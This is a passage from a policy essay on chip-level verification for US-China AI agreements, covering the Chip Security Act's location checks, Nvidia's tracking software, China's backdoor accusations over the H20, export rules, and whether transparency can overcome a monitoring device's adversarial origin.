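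By early December, the last congressional leader whose consent the bills needed had agreed to include them in the final defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, so the Chip Security Act was not law. The Act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

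### How a chip can show where it is

The location check in the bill relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the reply. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and this one has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther from the server than

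150 × t kilometers

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out mainland China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 300 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than 750 kilometers.

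Smugglers could fake a chip's location by extracting its key and using an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place. Delaying the reply wouldn't help them, because it only makes the chip look farther away.

Under a treaty, inspectors could use the same method to detect when chips left their declared data centers. It would disclose little beyond each chip's approximate position and wouldn't require the ability to disable the chip. But it wouldn't show what the chip is doing or who is using it. A chip could sit in a Malaysian data center, as its license requires, while a Chinese company rented it over the internet.

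### Nvidia's case against kill switches, and its own tracking software

Nvidia publicly opposed built-in controls. On August 5, 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a secret way into a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would look for, and pointed to the Clipper chip as a warning. He added that phone owners can choose whether to turn on software that finds or wipes a lost phone, but a chip's owner could not remove a kill switch wired into it.

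His security argument is strong against a hidden or permanent shut-off but much weaker against a location check, which doesn't need a shut-off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed location checks too, and in March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

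By then the company had built something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. A year later, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use it. Eastland reports that companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips will have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

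Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor in Reber's sense, because Nvidia has announced it and its stated purpose is to report on chips rather than stop them. But his comparison with the phone depended on the owner having a choice, and these customers no longer have one. Chinese officials can now point to an American chipmaker that collects information about foreign data centers for the US government.

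### The Chinese summons over the H20

China officially objected before any of this software was compulsory. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

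The regulator's public statement contained no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Instead, it gave two reasons for concern. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first claim was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act eleven weeks earlier.

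Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Outsiders had no good way to test this because the chips are mostly closed. The regulator had asked Nvidia to prove that no backdoors existed, which even an honest company could not have done by submitting documents.

State media took up the accusation. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to regain Chinese users' trust by providing convincing proof of security. On August 10, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown of the H20. It added that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

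Those last complaints have nothing to do with backdoors and suggest a commercial motive. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning made foreign ones less attractive. The fear may still have been sincere. A government that expected its rival to cut off supplies would have reason to favor domestic chips whether or not the H20 was safe.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers could use only domestic chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. By then, proof that the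 H20 had no backdoor would probably have changed little.

### Sales and restrictions in late 2026

Foreign suppliers have lost most of the Chinese market, although analysts disagree about how quickly. The research firm TrendForce once estimated that their share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent to 21 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a later TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies will supply nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025. In December 2025, TrendForce had expected the Chinese share for 2026 to be only about 50 percent. The 21 percent and 90 percent estimates use different starting points, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far the market moved.

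The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia alone had 66 percent of the market in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and was on track for 8 percent in 2026. Figures from the Chinese website Guancha put Nvidia at 55 percent in 2025, with Huawei second at 20 percent. These counts cannot fully account for smuggled chips. Chinese manufacturers also may not be able to make enough chips to replace the American ones, so the total supply could shrink even as their share grows.

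Both governments have contributed to the decline. Washington still allowed licensed sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. He attributed this to China trying to build its own range of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Eastland reports that Nvidia then told investors it had stopped selling the H200 in China.

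New American restrictions also limit the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop them from using data centers in third countries to get around export controls. Commerce released it on November 16, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how it works. Suppliers need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent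 to

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The rule relies on paperwork to find out who is using the chips. Suppliers must keep records of how data centers check their customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

### Talks without a means of verification

The two governments were negotiating about AI while these restrictions grew. In September 2026 they agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI that excluded export controls. Excluding them made the talks easier to start, but it left out the dispute most likely to affect whether China would accept a device on its chips.

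According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice or announced any means of monitoring it.

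Chip-monitoring devices would be poorly suited to verifying this promise. A network tap could record that a model had recommended a strike, but not whether an officer had thought about the recommendation before approving it. Neither military would likely let the other put taps in its command centers. A limit on large training runs would be much easier to check, but the two governments have not agreed to one.

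### How much of China's computing an American mechanism would cover

A mechanism found only in American chips would cover a small and shrinking part of China's computing. Suppose Chinese buyers keep acquiring 4 million AI chips a year, about the number that Guancha gives for 2025, when 59 percent came from Nvidia and AMD. If the foreign share is 10 percent from 2026 onward, American chips will make up 22 percent of all those bought from 2025 through 2028:

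(2.36 + 3 × 0.4) / 16 ≈ 0.22

If the mechanism appears only in chips sold from the start of 2028, it will cover 400,000 of the 16 million chips, or 2.5 percent. American chips are usually faster, but even if each did three times the work of a Chinese chip, those with the mechanism would provide only about 5 percent of the computing power. A software update could in principle add the mechanism to older American chips, but their Chinese owners would have little reason to install it.

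The true figure could be lower still. The Chip Security Act is meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China, so if it succeeds, most of the chips with its mechanisms will be outside China. Chinese companies could use some of them remotely, but the November rule restricts that too.

Huizenga's text addresses part of the problem. It would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and went against national security interests, and if the department's other powers couldn't deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. A waiver would help American companies compete with Huawei, but it would further reduce the number of chips with a mechanism.

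A treaty would therefore need a way to monitor Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Network taps could do this without any change to the chips. The designers would need Chinese chipmakers' cooperation to put guarantee processors beside Chinese chips. Washington would also have to decide how much to trust reports about Chinese chips whose circuits and firmware it couldn't fully inspect, much as Beijing had to with the H20.

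## Whether technical transparency can overcome an adversarial origin

A device has an adversarial origin if one rival state conceived, built or imposed it to restrict or monitor the other. Engineers can fix some of the problems this causes, but others lie outside the device. If Nvidia had published every circuit and line of firmware in its H20 chip, it might have answered the charge that the chip had a backdoor, but China's internet regulator would still have complained that American lawmakers wanted to track exported chips.

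### Four parts of an origin

Trust in a verification device depends partly on who designed and made it. Chinese engineers who examine an American monitor will look for a hidden switch because Americans had the chance to install one.

Trust also depends on whose law can compel the maker. Even an honest company may later have to obey an order from its government. British examiners could read Huawei's source code, but they couldn't change what Chinese law might require of the company.

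Who keeps the records and keys also matters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the location checks in the Chip Security Act on the grounds that companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure an American worried about government surveillance, but a Chinese buyer would notice that many of those companies are American and that the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own register of exported chips.

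Finally, a government sends a political signal when it accepts the device. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers come to associate American chips with enforcement. Their products would only have to be "less politically encumbered", not better. Similarly, a government that accepts a rival's monitor may look as if it has given in, whatever the monitor does.

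The table shows how each design affects these four parts. "Removes" means that a state no longer has to rely on its rival for that part, if the design works as intended.

| Design | Who designed and made it | Whose law can compel the maker | Who keeps records and keys | What acceptance signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open design with reproducible firmware | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
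| Joint design and supervised production | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves alone | Reduces |
| Neutral certifier | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces |
| Shared custody of root and update keys | Leaves alone | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Yes-or-no attestation | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces | Leaves alone |
| Taps and sealed rooms, with each side using its own computers | Removes | Removes | Reduces | Leaves alone |
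| The same device in both countries | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces |

Open firmware gives some protection against the maker's home government, because a secretly ordered change would alter the firmware's hash. Shared custody of the signing keys protects against an order to sign an update. An American court could make an American company sign, but the update would also need Beijing's signature.

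Taps and sealed rooms do best on the first two parts. Beijing checks everything that leaves the American tap, so it matters much less who made the tap or who can give its maker orders. But the design doesn't improve the political signal and may make it worse, because it puts foreign equipment and foreign inspectors inside the data center. No design can remove the signal altogether, because it depends on what the two governments have done to each other.

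### The skeptical argument

A skeptic could argue that these remedies will never be enough:

1. Transparency shows what a device does now, but not what its maker will later require.
2. The same records and functions could help a rival deny computing power if the agreement fails.
3. A state that judges by the worst case will not accept that risk.
4. Transparency alone therefore cannot win acceptance.

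Nvidia's location software is good evidence for the claim about later demands, because it went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year. Someone who had read all of its code in 2025 would have learned nothing about the decision to make it compulsory.

However, an inspection can show both what a device does and who can change it. No one can update a tap with fixed circuits, and if Beijing holds a veto over updates to a guarantee processor, no one can update it over Beijing's objection. In both cases, an inspection today gives Beijing information about how the device will behave in five years.

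Technical transparency doesn't show whether Washington will ask for a second device or withhold spare parts for the first. Beijing could refuse a new demand. Aarne and Petrie emphasize that if flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) only verify, the chips' user always knows what it is verifying and can decline. But they also expect other states to retaliate against a state that stops verifying. A skeptic is therefore right to worry about what the maker's government might ask for, though not about what a well-designed device might do later.

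### What a rival could keep if the agreement failed

Records collected for a treaty could have other uses. Cankaya describes his system as a "versatile platform" whose evidence can identify each pass through a model and show when and on what hardware it ran. The same evidence would help an official work out which Chinese data centers did the most valuable work.

Aarne and Petrie want a different kind of record, a registry of flexHEG devices, other AI chips, data centers, chip factories and chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would use it to look for tampering, trace violations to particular owners and detect stockpiling of unmonitored chips. If the agreement collapsed, each side would still have a record of the other's computing industry, close to what a government would want for writing export controls or choosing targets for sabotage.

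The registry would also need a definition of an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie point to the one in American export controls as a "proof of concept and starting point", though they don't propose its exact thresholds. This is reasonable because few other definitions have had to withstand determined evasion. But it would put American export-control language into the treaty's first draft.

American policy proposals also openly combine cooperation and denial. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up verification technology so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to "increase US leverage in international negotiations". Policymakers in Washington can see these aims as compatible, because a lead can look like a way to gain time for safety,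 but Beijing may see verification as part of the same plan to extend the American lead.

The best way to address fears of a later breakdown is to build devices that would be of little use to a former partner. A monitor with no shut-off function can't stop anyone's chips, so Washington would have only the export controls it already has. In Cankaya's system the prover keeps the traffic, so Beijing could delete it after a breakdown, leaving Washington with only hashes, old verdicts and some idea of how busy each data center had been. Records of individual chips would also lose value within a few years as owners replaced the chips.

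This reply works better for taps than for the registry. Buildings and factories last much longer than chips, and a treaty meant to find secret data centers would almost certainly need some record of where chips had gone. There would also be pressure to restore the shut-off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a government claimed to have lost some chips, denying those chips a license to run could help rebuild confidence. This would solve a real verification problem, but it would also give someone the power to disable chips, which is the power Beijing fears most.

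### States that judge by the worst case

Some officials seem to reason as the skeptic expects. Matt Pottinger, who helped shape American policy on China as the National Security Council's Asia director, calls the idea of building trust with China's leaders "an oxymoron" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Beijing and Washington don’t trust each other*. The newspaper reports that leaders in Beijing believe the United States wants to overthrow the Communist Party. Aarne and Petrie accept that many key states could find enforced rules unacceptable, because they would fear staying bound by them after a rival had secretly freed its own chips from them.

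But a strict worst-case rule would be far too restrictive, because it would require a state to refuse every inspection. In the worst case, the agreement fails whether or not the state accepts the device, and accepting it gives the rival some extra information. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless accepted inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors outside one in Votkinsk.

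Governments evidently weigh how likely failure is and what it would cost. Suppose a state gains B if the agreement lasts and loses r if it fails and the rival exploits the device. If q is the chance that the agreement lasts, accepting is worthwhile when

q × B > (1 − q) × r, or q > r / (B + r)

If the device could shut down the state's chips, r, the state's loss if the agreement failed, might be three times B, its gain if the agreement lasted. The agreement would then need a better than 75 percent chance of lasting to be worthwhile. If removing the shut-off and limiting the records cut r to a quarter of B, a 20 percent chance would be enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how engineers can reduce the harm a failed agreement would do, even though they have little influence over whether it lasts.

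A right to withdraw would also lower r, because Beijing could unplug the taps as relations worsened. It would lower B too, because Washington could leave just as quickly. A notice period of a few months might be a sensible compromise, but a government that expected war would probably ignore it.

China and the United States have also tolerated each other's technology when it was useful. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities implicitly allowed researchers to reach American AI models through overseas proxies. Airbnb reportedly uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer service. But a company can switch models in an afternoon, and both governments are now becoming less tolerant. China has told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance, and American officials are moving toward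 blocking Chinese models. The skeptic's premise is too strong as a general rule about states, but these two are moving closer to it.

### How much the skeptic's conclusion proves

Transparency alone probably can't win acceptance, but that doesn't have to stop designers. Aarne and Petrie don't propose relying on transparency by itself, and they expect that sufficiently suspicious states may insist on redesigning the device from scratch.

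Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational even without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. On this view, the device's origin matters less to Beijing than whether the device provides the evidence it wants about American AI. But Wagman also calls for "enforceable brakes", and if those were built into the chips, Beijing would again have to ask who could apply them.

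### Two identical devices

Two physically identical monitors could have different origins. American officials might have commissioned one to enforce export controls, while a joint team of American and Chinese engineers might have designed the other for a treaty. Since both devices would do the same things, it may seem irrational to accept one and refuse the other.

In practice, Beijing couldn't know that they were identical. It would have to inspect both, and its inspectors might miss something. Suppose Beijing begins by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the export-control device contains a backdoor and a 2 percent chance that the joint one does, and that its inspectors find 90 percent of backdoors. If they find nothing, the chance that the export-control device is rigged falls to

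(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent

The same calculation gives 0.2 percent for the joint device. Origin is still useful evidence about whatever the inspectors did not see. If the inspectors could find 99 percent of backdoors, the figure for the export-control device would drop to about 0.25 percent, so better inspection can make up for most of the difference in origin.

Inspecting an American device can't give China the other benefits of developing one jointly. After a joint project, China would have engineers who understood the device and could repair it, and probably a say in its successor. An American product would leave China dependent on its maker. A Chinese leader would also find it easier to defend a device that Chinese engineers had helped to invent.

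Research can be open without being a joint effort between rival states. Writing for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend open, publicly funded research on hardware verification, perhaps through a program modeled on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to give policymakers "a powerful new instrument". Given that model, a Chinese official might well doubt that Chinese policymakers would get to use the instrument. Inviting Chinese engineers to take part from the start would probably do more to make the result acceptable to Beijing than publishing it afterwards.

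### Security features that companies adopted first

A device might avoid the problem of an adversarial origin if companies had already adopted it for their own reasons. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of confidential computing, which chip companies developed for commercial customers. Harack argues that its uses go far beyond this "origin story". In one demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one of them. Each could learn the result without seeing the others' data.

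Commercial adoption makes such a feature look much less like a political concession, because a Chinese cloud company that used it to reassure customers would not be giving in to Washington. It also lets engineers find faults before a treaty depends on the device. Some commercial verification already comes from China. Moonshot AI's Kimi model family, for example, has a "Vendor Verifier", although it works only for models with public weights, because the person checking has to run a copy for comparison.

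Commercial origin helps less with the other parts. Most companies that make confidential computing for AI chips are American, and American law can compel them. Harack warns that they didn't design it to withstand attacks by great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to bet on it holding if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial security features may depend so heavily on a company's own processors that other manufacturers couldn't easily copy them. Huawei might then have to build its own version, which the United States would have to inspect.

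A commercial device can also acquire an adversarial purpose later, as Nvidia's location software arguably did. Beijing would care as much about who could repurpose such a device as about who first thought of it.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have often responded to the motives they see behind American proposals. In September 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls to slow AI development and about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to the framing, not taking a position on any particular mechanism. Zhao noted that Amodei had paired his proposal to slow down with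 blocking chip sales to China, and expected Beijing to judge such proposals by their effects on competition as well as their safety benefits.

The Foreign Ministry took a similar position in November, when the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains and stop the smuggling of sensitive technology. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Opening a device's source code would not address any of these objections.

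Other Chinese statements leave more room for agreement. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition over AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In September 2026, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said of dialogue on AI that "we should go ahead and build up", then asked, "So how can we manage the balance?" Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and red lines around nuclear command systems. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy; a monitoring device would need definitions at least as exact.

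Very few people in China seem to work on verification devices. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people discussed verification for AI treaties. They judged that China had a small but growing AI safety community, but that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" there. This was an outsiders' judgment, and the participants were still debating when and how to involve Chinese researchers.

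Since then, some Chinese scholars have taken up the subject. Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) with ten others. The paper, which appeared on November 24, 2026, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for "mutually trusted R&D". It shows that scholars from both sides can agree on a research agenda, but it doesn't commit either government. China would still need chip engineers and hardware security specialists before it could help design a monitor.

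### What Americans want from the talks

The American objection to a treaty is often about feasibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear weapons on Fox News: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) also reports his claim that China has already rejected a slowdown. Working taps would address Sacks's point about verification much more directly than they would Beijing's complaints about motive. But participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how far even a proven system would change leaders' minds. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing, while others thought governments were racing because they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

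Many American specialists want to postpone the question. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting official talks to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. They don't want an arms-control deal, a binding treaty or bargaining over chips. Each side would describe its methods for testing and controlling models, and adopt whatever it found useful from the other's. They credit this idea to Matt Sheehan, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

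Parallel action avoids the problem of origin because neither side has to accept anything from the other, but it also gives neither side evidence that the other has kept a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after a gradual process had restored some trust. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has a more ambitious goal and favors agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

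Even if leaders were willing to accept a verification device, they might have nobody ready to approve it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The American center that tests advanced models has no power to regulate them, and China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. A treaty would need officials who could both understand a report on a tap's circuits and commit their government to accepting the tap.

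### A Chinese monitor in an American data center

Washington would have to accept at home whatever it asked of Beijing. Suppose a Chinese state laboratory wanted to install a tap it had designed on the cables of a Virginia data center that trains a leading American model. The tap would have a public design and no shut-off, and American equipment would check every bit it sent.

Under present policies, Washington would almost certainly refuse a Chinese network tap. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese AI models from their systems, as MacCarthy reports, and some state attorneys general want Congress to ban them from all government devices. A tap would be more sensitive than a chatbot on an official's phone, because it would receive a copy of everything that crossed the cables it monitored. If the agreement were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve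 it, and opponents could easily campaign against it.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah show that a treaty can make such an arrangement acceptable if Americans get the same access in return. The comparison is imperfect because those inspectors watched what left a factory and could be followed and searched, whereas a tap in Virginia would sit beside a private company's commercial secrets. The company might sue or move its most valuable work elsewhere.

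If American officials would reject the Chinese tap even with all of its protections, they have no technical reason to expect Beijing to accept an American one. They could learn a lot by listing the terms that would change their minds, which might include holding each batch of hashes until American equipment had checked it, owning every device that could interrupt the traffic, and choosing which inspectors could enter. Beijing would be entitled to the same terms, and the list would be a better first draft of a specification than a mechanism from an export-control bill.

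Identical devices would still expose the two countries to different risks. Washington would worry most about theft because American companies have the more advanced models, while Beijing would worry most about losing control of the many American chips China still runs. A fair agreement might therefore need stricter limits on leaks from American data centers and stricter protection against shutdown for Chinese ones.

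The rule being verified could favor one side more than the devices that check it do. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state might either accept limits that stop it from getting too far ahead, or keep its lead and promise not to use AI to threaten other states' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They expect the leader to prefer the second. A state that is behind may prefer limits on the leader, and has reason to press for them early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain. A training cap that held the United States and China at their present levels would suit neither preference if it preserved the American lead, and China could reject the cap even if it had built all the monitors itself.
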